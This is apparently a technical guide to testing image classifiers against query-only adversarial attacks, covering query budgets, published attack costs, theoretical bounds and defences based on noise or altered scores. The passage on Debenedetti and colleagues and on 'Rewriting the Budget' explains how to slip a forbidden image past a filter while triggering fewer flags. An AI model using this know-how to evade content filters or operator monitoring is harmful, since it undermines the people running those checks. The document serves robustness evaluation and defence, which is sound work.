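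The final images are also very close to the decision boundary, so rounding their pixel values to whole numbers when saving them can restore the correct label. The tester should save each image, check its distance from the original and query the model on the saved version before counting the attack as a success. If the label has changed back and some of the budget is left, moving the image slightly further from the original will often make the model misclassify it again.

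## Setting a query budget

A query-only attack that stops too early overstates robustness, as Square Attack did on the Pang model. The tester has to choose a *query budget*, the maximum number of times an attack may query the model per image. This is separate from the perturbation budget.

### What published attacks cost

The number of queries an attack needs depends partly on its goal. An *untargeted* attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular label chosen in advance. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested label-only attacks with both goals. For a targeted attack, its own method takes a picture of the chosen class and notes whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the original. It then uses one query to check whether moving every pixel that way leads to the chosen class. Once it finds a direction that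 does, it refines the direction as RayS does.

In the table below, the GuidedRay rows come from that paper. The DPAttack and HopSkipJump rows come from Liu and colleagues, who designed DPAttack, and the last two rows come from Xu and colleagues. The score-based rows are older results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, Hayes, and Croce and Hein. Success is the share of attacked images to which the model gave a wrong label, or the chosen label in a targeted attack, within the perturbation limit. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and $d$ is the number of pixel values.

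| Attack | Reads | Goal | Images and model | Perturbation limit | Query limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% |
| SPSA | Scores | Targeted | ImageNet, ordinary | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | Not reached | 100% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | $\ell_\infty$, 0.031 | 5,000 | 39% |
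| DPAttack | Labels | Untargeted | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Untargeted | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 1,000 | 20.5% |
| GuidedRay | Labels | Untargeted | ImageNet, ordinary DenseNet-121 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 5,000 | 93.9% |
| GuidedRay | Labels | Untargeted | CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.01 | 5,000 | 56.6% |
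| GuidedRay | Labels | Targeted | CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 5,000 | 81.0% |
| GuidedRay | Labels | Targeted | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 5,000 | 5.7% |
| GuidedRay | Labels | Targeted | ImageNet, ordinary DenseNet-121 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% |
| ARS-OPT | Labels | Untargeted | ImageNet, CLIP | $\ell_2$, $\sqrt{0.001d}$ | 10,000 | 30.7% |
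| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | Labels | Untargeted | ImageNet, CLIP | $\ell_2$, $\sqrt{0.001d}$ | 10,000 | 78.8% |

Attacks that use only labels once needed far more queries than attacks that use scores, but the gap is now small on easy targets. With a limit of 3,000 queries, DPAttack fooled all 200 of its ImageNet pictures, using 180 queries on average. Square Attack needed 73 at the same perturbation limit and on the same kind of network, though with different pictures. HopSkipJump fooled only about a fifth of the pictures that DPAttack was tested on, so a query budget that is ample for one label-only attack may be far too small for another.

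Rows with different perturbation limits are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay could change each pixel three times as much when it had to reach a chosen label as when any wrong label would do, and it scored 81.0% on the targeted attack and 56.6% on the untargeted one. On ImageNet, the targeted attack failed on most images even with a limit of 0.2 (51 brightness steps out of 255), which is far more than most robustness tests allow.

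### What drives the cost

With the same number of queries, an attack estimates a direction less accurately on an image with more pixel values. The formula from Ma and colleagues gives an expected cosine of 0.20 from 200 label queries on a CIFAR image, but only 0.03 on a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 49 times as many values. Getting back to 0.20 would take about 9,800 queries per step. Attacks avoid many of these extra queries by searching among coarse patterns. Xu and colleagues reduced ARS-OPT's average Euclidean change on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries from 9.30 to 3.92 by restricting it to patterns of 56 by 56 pixels.

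The information in each answer also matters. If a label test comes out "wrong" with probability $p$, the answer carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information on average. This is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0.08 bits when one of them comes up 99% of the time. This is why label-only attacks search near the decision boundary. Square Attack also takes just one bit from each score, namely whether the loss improved, but it can get useful bits before it reaches the boundary.

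An attack needs more queries when the decision boundary is further from the image. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from most images, and GuidedRay's success in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.0% to 5.7% when Yuan and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained model. The starting direction also matters because it affects how far away the attack first meets the boundary. In Liu and colleagues' tests, directions of random Gaussian noise met the boundary at an average pixel change of 0.363, about seven times the limit of 0.05. DPAttack's starting directions, which imitate the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the image, met it at 0.078.

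Prior knowledge can save more queries than a better search algorithm. Against CLIP, PARS-OPT with two substitute models fooled 48.7% of images within 2,000 queries, while ARS-OPT, which has no substitute, fooled 30.7% within 10,000. Pictures of the chosen class help in a targeted attack. On ImageNet, a direction derived from one such picture reached the chosen class about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for one derived from a picture of another class. Giving GuidedRay 30 pictures instead of one raised its success rate after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. RayS, which used none, failed on all 1,000 images.

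### What theory can guarantee

A counting argument gives a simple lower bound on the number of queries. Suppose the attacker is unsure which of many possible models is behind the service, and any particular altered image would fool it with probability at most $\alpha$. After $Q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have seen at most $2^Q$ different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final image. The probability of success is therefore at most $2^Q\alpha$, and an attacker who wants to succeed with probability $s$ needs

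$$Q \geq \log_2\frac{s}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million, a 50% chance of success takes at least 19 queries.

*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a trained classifier. The classifier's decision boundary depends on a random training set and often on random choices during training. If these make the boundary very unpredictable (high *entropy*, in the paper's terms), an attacker who does not know them needs many queries to locate it precisely. The bound grows with a measure of this entropy. However, the paper defines a successful attack as finding a perturbation that moves a large enough share of all inputs into the regions where the model is wrong, which is different from fooling the model on one image. The bound also does not apply to a white-box tester, who has the trained weights and therefore knows the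 boundary.

Other results give a number of queries that is *enough*. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who draws random directions made of plus and minus signs and hopes that one will have a cosine of at least $\zeta$ with the gradient. To find one with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

$$m \geq -(\ln \delta)\, e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

directions, where $C$ is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR image, a cosine of 0.1 and a 50% chance, this is about 15 trillion even with $C = 1$. The bound is loose, since a bell-curve approximation for a gradient spread evenly over the pixels gives about 45 million. Either number is hopeless compared with the 200 queries that Sign-OPT needs for an expected cosine of 0.20, because Sign-OPT combines its answers instead of waiting for one lucky direction.

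Regular patterns in the gradient reduce the cost further. Suppose the gradient's signs form $K$ blocks, with block $k$ containing $|B_k|$ pixel values of the same sign. Liu and colleagues show that a RayS-type search then needs a number of queries at least proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 \frac{d}{|B_k|}$$

to recover every sign, assuming that the starting direction is slightly better than chance. On a CIFAR image, the sum is about 1,460 for 192 blocks of 16 values and 35,600 if every value is its own block. An attack can succeed long before it has every sign right, so neither number is a minimum for fooling the model.

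Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem shows how the input dimension enters the cost of ARS-OPT. If $g(r_T)$ is the distance to the boundary after $T$ iterations and $g(r^*)$ is the smallest possible distance, then for an idealised version of the attack

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(r_T) - g(r^*)\big] \leq \frac{c_0}{\big(1 + c_1 A T\big)^2}, \qquad A = \frac{2(q-1) + \pi}{\pi d}.$$

Here $q$ is the number of directions per iteration. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ depend on the starting point, the attack's settings and how quickly the gradient of $g$ can change. When $q$ is large, $A$ is close to $2q/(\pi d)$, so the number of iterations needed to reach a given gap is proportional to $d/q$. Each iteration uses about $q$ queries, so the total number of queries is proportional to $d$. Doubling $q$ therefore halves the number of iterations but saves almost no queries.

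The theorem applies only when $g$ is smooth and convex, which may not be true for a masked model. The tester therefore cannot calculate a safe query budget from these formulas and has to find one by experiment.

### Why the average number of queries misleads

Papers often report the average number of queries over successful attacks only, so an attack that fools just the easy images looks efficient. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test with a limit of 3,000 queries, one version of a label-only attack called Bounce averaged 196 queries but succeeded on 23% of the images, while ADBA averaged 236 and succeeded on 99%.

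The average query count also depends on the query limit. With a limit of 300, ADBA succeeded on 79.5% of images and averaged 104 queries. With a limit of 5,000, it succeeded on 100% and averaged 249, because the higher limit let it finish the harder images.

Plotting the success rate against the query budget avoids both problems. For example, Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks with a pixel limit of 0.03 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. The figures are success rates in per cent on the same 1,000 images.

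| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 5.2 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 1,664 |
| Bounce | 3.7 | 10.8 | 41.5 | 69.5 | 2,568 |

RayS is better at 500 and 1,000 queries, and Bounce is better at 3,000 and 5,000. The paper also reports that RayS was first to fool 20% of the images, after 1,329 queries, and Bounce was first to reach 30%, after 2,133, so the curves must cross between those two points. RayS is the better choice for a tester with 1,000 queries per image, and Bounce for one with 5,000. A tester who relied on the averages in the last column would choose RayS at any budget.

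If the tester needs a single number, it should include the failures. Let $N_i$ be the number of queries that image $i$ needed, or infinity if the attack failed, and let $S(q)$ be the success rate after $q$ queries. Counting each failure as a full run of $Q$ queries gives an average that equals the area above the success curve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(N_i, Q) = \int_0^Q \big(1 - S(q)\big)\, dq.$$

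With $Q = 5{,}000$, this average is about 3,700 for RayS and 3,310 for Bounce, which reverses the order in the table. The plot is still better because the average does not show the crossing.

The ranking of other attacks also changes with the number of queries. On Inception-v4, GeoDA, an attack that treats the boundary as nearly flat, had a much smaller average Euclidean change than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (20.12 against 48.23) but a larger one after 10,000 (9.69 against 8.79). *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos) reports that Triangle Attack did best on two ResNets up to about 3,000 queries, after which the paper's own attack, DACES, overtook it.

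### A tester's costs and an outsider's

A tester with a copy of the model is limited mainly by computing time, and the number of queries is only a rough guide to how much an attack needs. Duwe and colleagues gave each attack 30,000 queries per image and timed four of them on the same graphics card. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Attack | Seconds per ImageNet picture | Time for 1,000 pictures, one after another |
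|---|---|---|
| DACES | 25.0 | 7 hours |
| CGBA | 75.2 | 21 hours |
| Triangle Attack | 126.0 | 35 hours |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 300.5 | 83 hours |

DACES and (1+1)-CMA-ES are evolutionary searches, which keep the best candidates and vary them at random. DACES generates 23 candidates at a time, so a graphics card can process many at once, while (1+1)-CMA-ES generates one and must test it before generating the next. A tester can partly make up for the slower pace of (1+1)-CMA-ES by attacking many images in parallel. HopSkipJump ran only on an ordinary processor and took 4,743 seconds per image, but DACES took 4,332 seconds on the same kind of hardware, so most of HopSkipJump's slowness came from the processor.

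An outsider may have to pay for each query and stay within a rate limit. At one query per second, 5,000 queries take 83 minutes for a single image. But attacking an ordinary commercial model may take far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues used DPAttack on Google Cloud Vision with a perturbation limit of 0.05, and it succeeded on every image with a median of 21 queries. Because of the fees, they compared it with only one other attack, ADBA, which succeeded on 53% of images.

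The outsider also risks being noticed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that counting all queries equally is wrong for security systems. Suppose someone wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter. The filter flags only the altered versions it recognises as forbidden, and after each flag the operator may slow down or suspend the account.

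Existing label-only attacks send many flagged queries because about half of the answers at the boundary are "forbidden". Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions that reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed many more. Which attack uses less of the budget depends on how heavily flagged queries are penalized. Suppose one attack sends 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, and another sends 4,000 with 100 flagged. If each flagged query counts as $k$ ordinary ones, the attacks use $500 + 500k$ and $3{,}900 + 100k$ of the budget. The second attack uses less only if $k$ is above 8.5.

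*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) goes further and adapts both the search for the boundary and the estimate of the gradient to any value of $k$. An ordinary binary search for the boundary queries the midpoint between a harmless version and a forbidden one, so about half of its queries are flagged. With $k = 10$, narrowing the gap to a thousandth of its length takes ten queries, which count as about 55 against the budget on average. The attacker can instead query a point about one sixth of the way from the harmless version to the forbidden one. This takes about 15 queries, but only two or three are flagged, so the total falls to about 39.

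These penalties matter for a claim that a deployed service is hard for outsiders to attack. They do not affect white-box robust accuracy, because a tester can run the model privately as often as the available compute allows. A report on a deployed service should therefore list total and flagged queries separately, so readers can apply their own value of $k$.

### When to stop

The tester can start with a few thousand queries per image, then keep doubling the budget until the success curve levels off. It is reasonable to stop after two doublings in a row that each break less than one per cent of the images. Most attacks can continue from where they stopped, and only on the images that have survived. Square Attack has to start again at each new budget, because its square sizes depend on the query limit. Even then, runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries together use less than twice as many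 queries as the last run alone. The tester should count an image as broken if any run broke it.

A small test set can make the curve look level by chance. If the last doubling of the query budget broke none of 400 surviving images, the true rate at which it breaks similar images could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. With 40 survivors, it could be about 7%.

A flat curve shows that the attack has stopped finding adversarial examples at a useful rate. It does not prove that none are left, or even that the same attack will find no more. Liu and colleagues' results for a CLIP model illustrate both problems. They attacked 200 photographs of everyday objects with a pixel limit of 0.05. The figures are success rates in per cent.

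| Attack | 1,000 queries | 3,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 25.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| RayS | 51.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| DPAttack | 78.5 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 |

HopSkipJump's success rate rose by only two points between 1,000 and 6,000 queries, so a tester using the criterion above might well have stopped there. By 30,000 queries it had risen another 10.5 points. RayS had already fooled the model on 82% of the images within 6,000 queries, so most of the images on which HopSkipJump failed had adversarial examples within the perturbation limit. The same thing can happen on a model that really is more robust. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.5% of images after 1,000 queries, while DPAttack succeeded on 50.5%.

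Once the curve is level, the tester will usually learn more from a different kind of attack than from doubling the query budget again. Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any of five attacks found for each ImageNet picture, and these averaged 1.44 in Euclidean distance. Without DACES, one of the five, the average rose to 2.26, even though the other four attacks had 30,000 queries each. Running all five takes up to 150,000 queries per picture, which is practical for a tester with a fast model but not for most outsiders. If a second attack breaks many of the pictures that survived the first, the first attack's curve leveled off because of that attack's own limits, and the tester should extend the second attack's budget in the same way.

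## Defences that disturb or watch the queries

A query-only attack compares the model's answers to different images, so it needs each answer to be for the exact image it sent. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that adding a little random noise to every incoming image, so that the model answers for a slightly different one, stops most query-only attacks with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Other defences distort the scores in a fixed pattern, or record the queries and look for signs of an attack. An attack may fail against such a defence because the defence disrupted its search, even though adversarial examples still exist.

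### How noise corrupts a comparison

Suppose a random model returns the right label for some image 60% of the time. A tester can query the image repeatedly and take a majority vote. If the label is right with probability $p$, the number of queries needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - 1/2)^2},$$

where $z$ is 2.33 for a 1% chance of a wrong result. With $p = 0.6$, this gives about 130 queries. With $p = 0.95$, three queries are enough, and with $p = 0.51$ the tester needs about 13,500. Label-only attacks suffer most, because they send most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where a little input noise makes two labels almost equally likely. An ordinary user's image is usually further from the boundary and gets the same label every time.

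Scores need averaging too. Suppose each reading has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attack wants to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two images. The difference between two averages of $n$ readings has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Making $\Delta$ twice as large as that takes

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

readings of each image. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 0.01, that is 200 readings per image, or 400 for one comparison. Square Attack's 5,000 queries in AutoAttack would pay for 12 such comparisons.

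With a single reading of each image, the comparison is correct about 56% of the time. A gradient estimate can still use these comparisons, because it adds up many of them and the errors partly cancel. Noise hurts random search more, because the search stores the lowest loss it has seen and compares every later proposal with it. If 1,000 proposals in a row leave the true loss unchanged, the lowest of their readings will be about 0.16 below the true loss by chance. If the next proposal then lowers the true loss by 0.01, the search will accept it only about once in 1,000 times. Querying the current candidate again alongside each new proposal removes this bias but doubles the number of queries.

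A tester can check for randomness by sending the same image 20 times before starting the attack. If the scores vary, their spread estimates $\sigma$, and the formula then gives the number of queries needed for a reliable comparison.

### PopSkipJump: adapting to random labels

HopSkipJump finds the decision boundary by binary search, which cannot recover from a wrong answer. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, a ten-query search gets every answer right only 60% of the time, and an early mistake sends it into the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigned the attack for models whose answers are partly random. The table shows the median size of the changes that three versions of the attack found on handwritten digits when the researchers replaced some of the model's answers with random labels. Sizes are Euclidean distances divided by the square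 root of the number of pixels, and the brackets give the number of queries relative to PopSkipJump.

| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (1) | 0.006 (0.90) | 0.005 (2.70) |
| 5% | 0.006 (1) | 0.022 (0.74) | 0.007 (2.35) |
| 10% | 0.006 (1) | 0.036 (0.73) | 0.013 (2.27) |

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical model of the line between the misclassified image, at $x = 0$, and the original, at $x = 1$. It assumes that the probability of getting the original label rises along an S-shaped curve:

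$$p(x) = \eta + \frac{1 - 2\eta}{1 + e^{-4s(x - z)}}.$$

Here $z$ is the location of the boundary, $s$ is the steepness of the curve, and $\eta$ is the rate of wrong answers that remains even far from the boundary. The attack starts with a grid of possible values for all three and gives every combination equal probability. It queries the point whose answer should be most informative, updates the probabilities and repeats.

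From this model, the attack calculates how many random directions it needs for its next step. For $d$ pixel values and $n$ directions, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction across the boundary is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{d-1}{n\alpha^2}}}.$$

$\alpha$ measures how strongly the label depends on the direction. At a point exactly on a sharp boundary, $\alpha = (1 - 2\eta)\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the attack can keep its accuracy by multiplying $n$ by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. That factor is 1.23 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong. At 40%, a majority vote at every point would multiply the queries by about 130. Trying 25 times as many directions once each takes far fewer queries, because the average over directions already cancels most of the noise.

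While searching for the boundary, PopSkipJump recalculates every ten queries how many directions it will need to test afterwards. It stops searching when ten more queries would save no more than ten later. It also tests directions much farther from the boundary point than HopSkipJump does, because labels very close to the boundary are nearly random. The majority-vote version of HopSkipJump became far more efficient when it used the same distance, but it still needed far more queries than PopSkipJump.

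Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the attack on networks protected by random dropout of units, added noise, or random cropping and resizing. After 32 iterations, it found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the randomness. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. However, the attack could need a million queries per image at high noise levels, so the conclusion holds only for an attacker who can make many queries.

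The final images can also lie slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the model's true probabilities to move each image onto the boundary for their measurements, which an outsider cannot do. A tester has to confirm each success with repeated queries and decide beforehand what counts as an error when the label varies. The majority label is a sensible choice because it defines the same boundary as the random model does.

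### What noise costs the defender

Stronger noise makes attacks need more queries but also makes the model less accurate. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) reports that input noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 raised a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy under PopSkipJump by almost 13 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy by almost 30. The model kept its ordinary accuracy only when the noise was below 0.02, but it needed noise of 0.05 to exceed 70% robust accuracy. These figures are more favourable to the defender than Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' conclusion. The attacker's query limit may explain part of the difference.

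Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the model's highest class probability is below a threshold $\tau$. For most genuine images, that probability is above $\tau$. At the decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed one half. A label-only attack that searches there is therefore always subject to the noise. With this rule, robust accuracy under PopSkipJump rose by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

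The threshold does not protect against an attacker with gradients, who has no need to query images near the boundary. That attacker can run PGD on the plain network until the wrong class has a probability above $\tau$, and the defence will add no noise to the resulting image. If the noise applies to every image, the attacker can average gradients over it with EOT. Zimmer and colleagues note that most randomisation is ineffective in the white-box setting, and they present their defence as protection against query-based attacks only.

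### Masked gradients behind a random choice

Randomness misleads a test most when it hides another fault. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end is convolutional and fully differentiable, and a skip connection adds its input to its output, so it needs to compute only a correction. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on PGD examples for at most one pass through the data, at a learning rate of about $10^{-6}$. The front end barely changed the images, yet the combined model became very hard to attack with gradients.

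They also built random ensembles, which choose one of three such models at random for each query. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of 8/255. PGD used 50 steps and five restarts. The finite-difference attack was a version of PGD that estimated the gradient from small groups of pixels.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Finite differences | BPDA |
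|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| One network with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

On a single network with a front end, Square Attack, which uses only queries, reduced accuracy to 1%, while PGD left it at 88% and AutoAttack's gradient attacks left it at 75%. The ensemble's random choice raised accuracy under Square Attack to 74%, but the ensemble was almost as easy to fool as the single network. BPDA, which here computed the gradient as if the front end did nothing, still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 3%.

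The third row separates the effect of masking from that of randomness. PGD broke the random ensemble without front ends, even though each gradient came from a randomly chosen network. Boytsov and colleagues found that all three networks had the same design, so a perturbation that worked on one worked on the others. Square Attack failed on the same ensemble because of the randomness. Two successive readings come from the same network only one time in three, so most comparisons measure differences between networks as well as between images. Only the ensemble with front ends resisted both attacks, since masking stopped PGD and randomness stopped Square Attack.

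The ImageNet results differ in that Square Attack did break the random ensembles without front ends, leaving 2% accuracy for ResNet-18, against 48% with front ends. It also left 2% on a single ResNet-18, and the finite-difference attack left 23% on both the single network and the ensemble without front ends. One would expect such close agreement if the ensemble's three members were copies of the same pretrained network, in which case choosing among them at random would not have changed the output.

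A random choice among three networks is a weak form of noise, because any one image has only three possible sets of scores. Ten repeated queries will return all three about 95% of the time. A tester who has the weights can avoid repeating queries by averaging the three networks' logits, running Square Attack on the resulting deterministic model, and then trying the images it produces on the real ensemble.

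Several checks would have exposed the masking. Accuracy stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which allows any image. Finite differences also did better than PGD on the single model with a front end. On a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples, without a front end, they did worse, leaving accuracy at 53% against 42% for PGD. Counting zero gradients would not have helped. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients and found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of entries smaller than 0.01.

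### AutoAttack on random models

When AutoAttack detects a random model, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests a different version. That version runs only APGD, from a single start, and averages 20 gradient draws at each step. Averaging reduces the noise in a gradient but doesn't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. The version also omits FAB and, more importantly, Square Attack, so it has no query-only attack that could reveal masked gradients.

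Boytsov and colleagues therefore added Square Attack to the random version. The expanded suite still missed nearly all adversarial images when the classifier behind the front end had been adversarially trained. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, again at 8/255. For the last column, the attackers made adversarial images against the classifier alone and passed them to the whole model.

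| Budget used in training | Model | No attack | Gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| 2/255 | Random choice of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | Single | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| 4/255 | Random choice of three | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | Single | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| 8/255 | Random choice of three | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

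The extended suite measured 90.8% robust accuracy for the random ensemble trained at 2/255, but a simple transfer attack reduced accuracy to 18.2%. The suite therefore overestimated the ensemble's robust accuracy by at least 72.6 percentage points.

The paper gives the first figure as 90.8% plus or minus 2.5 points and calls this a 99% confidence interval. The width doesn't fit. On 500 images, the standard error is

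$$\sqrt{\frac{0.908 \times 0.092}{500}} = 0.0129,$$

or 1.29 points. A 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, which gives 2.5 points, while a 99% interval would be 3.3. Boytsov et al. (2025), the final journal version, still has the 99% label. The slip changes nothing in the argument, but it is a reminder of what such an interval covers. It allows for the luck of drawing these 500 images and not others. It makes no allowance for a weak attack, which in this case caused an error about 29 times as large as the stated margin.

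Random ensembles do not generally defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different designs, without front ends, and trained them on adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD did poorly, leaving accuracy at 64% to 67%, because a perturbation for one design often failed on another. The members' gradients were sound, so the extended AutoAttack could succeed by averaging them. It reduced accuracy to 29% to 47%, slightly below the three networks' average when PGD attacked each one separately.

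### Scores altered in a fixed pattern

An attacker can average out random noise, but not a fixed rule for altering the scores, such as AAA from Chen and colleagues. AAA's simpler version reverses the margin's direction within each interval, so an attacker can beat it by looking for higher reported margins instead of lower ones. The version with a sine curve was meant to stop this. With the published settings, its reported margin falls from 6 to 0.2 as the real margin falls from 6 to 4.3. The reported margin then climbs to 5.8 as the real one falls to 1.7, and then both fall to zero.

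An attack that only accepts lower values gets stuck near 4.3, and one that only accepts higher values makes no progress at the start. *Dashed Line Defense* tested a search that switches between the two whenever it stalls, and this search can follow the whole curve. The paper then proposes a rule with no smooth stretches to follow. It divides the margin into intervals of width $\tau$, as AAA does, and cuts each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two formulas. If $u$ is the distance of the real margin above the bottom of its interval, $b$, the reported margin is either

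$$b + h\tau + (1-h)u \qquad \text{or} \qquad b + h\tau - hu.$$

With the paper's settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the rule gives these values.

| Real margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | 4.39 |

An attack that moves from 4.1 to 4.0 measures a large improvement and accepts the step. Whichever band the attack lands in, every further step in the right direction then looks worse unless it is big enough to leave the interval. Searching for higher values doesn't help for long, because the other formula then misleads the attack.

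The paper compared the defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly. Square Attack had 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| How the search accepts changes | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | AAA, simple | AAA, sine | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss only | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Sometimes a higher loss | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
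| A higher loss, less and less often | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Switches direction when it stalls | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |

*Dashed Line Defense* treats 60.9% as its worst-case robust accuracy. But the search behind that figure is weak even against the undefended network, which kept 58.1% accuracy under it and only 1.6% under the ordinary search. A better attack on the dashed-line rule may well exist, but a white-box test hardly needs one, because the rule never changes a label. Every adversarial image for the undefended network also fools the defended one, so the true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 1.6%.

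The paper also proves that the ordinary search would almost never succeed against a randomised version of the rule, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that a single change to the image alters the scores only slightly and that the original margin is at least $\tau$. In the experiment, the ordinary search beat the randomised version on about 30% of the images, so these assumptions evidently fail for many of them. For example, Square Attack's large early squares can change the scores a great deal at once.

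### Steering the attacker's gradient

A more elaborate defence computes, for every query, which false scores would mislead an attacker most. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write $f$ for the real margin between the top two probabilities and $\tilde{f}$ for the reported one, and look for probabilities that minimise

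$$\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde{f}(x) \rangle.$$

The more negative this product is, the more directly the reported gradient opposes the real one. The defence keeps the top label and limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5. The comparison with earlier defences used a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. The Bandits attack reuses earlier gradient estimates.

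| Defence | Ordinary accuracy lost, in points | Square Attack success | Bandits success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Noise on the input | 1.0 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6 | 64.1% | 47.7% |
| Logits multiplied by a random factor | 0 | 47.3% | 25.1% |
| AAA, sine | 0.1 | 43.4% | 38.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 30.7% | 28.1% |

Square Attack's successes took 11 queries on average under gradient confusion, compared with 112 on the undefended network. The attack seems to have fooled the easiest images with its first few patterns and then stalled on the rest, which suggests that the defence disrupts the search.

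However, the disruption is weaker than the method's aim implies. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten images, the angle between the reported and real gradients averaged about 25 to 28 degrees, whereas opposed gradients would be 180 degrees apart. At 27 degrees the cosine is 0.89, so a short step along the reported gradient would make 89% as much progress as one along the real gradient. Javeri and colleagues also prove that, for very small steps, a random search misjudges a proposal with probability at least the angle divided by 180 degrees. That lower bound is 15% here, an error rate that a search with more than 1,000 queries could probably tolerate.

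They tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on an ImageNet transformer, one of which averaged over ten random draws. These succeeded on 24% and 30% of the images, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Neither adaptation was therefore suited to this defence, and the results are weak evidence of how well an attack designed for it would do.

The defence also makes the probabilities less accurate for honest users. On ImageNet, the reported probabilities differed from the real ones by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as under AAA. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, possibly because the method rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

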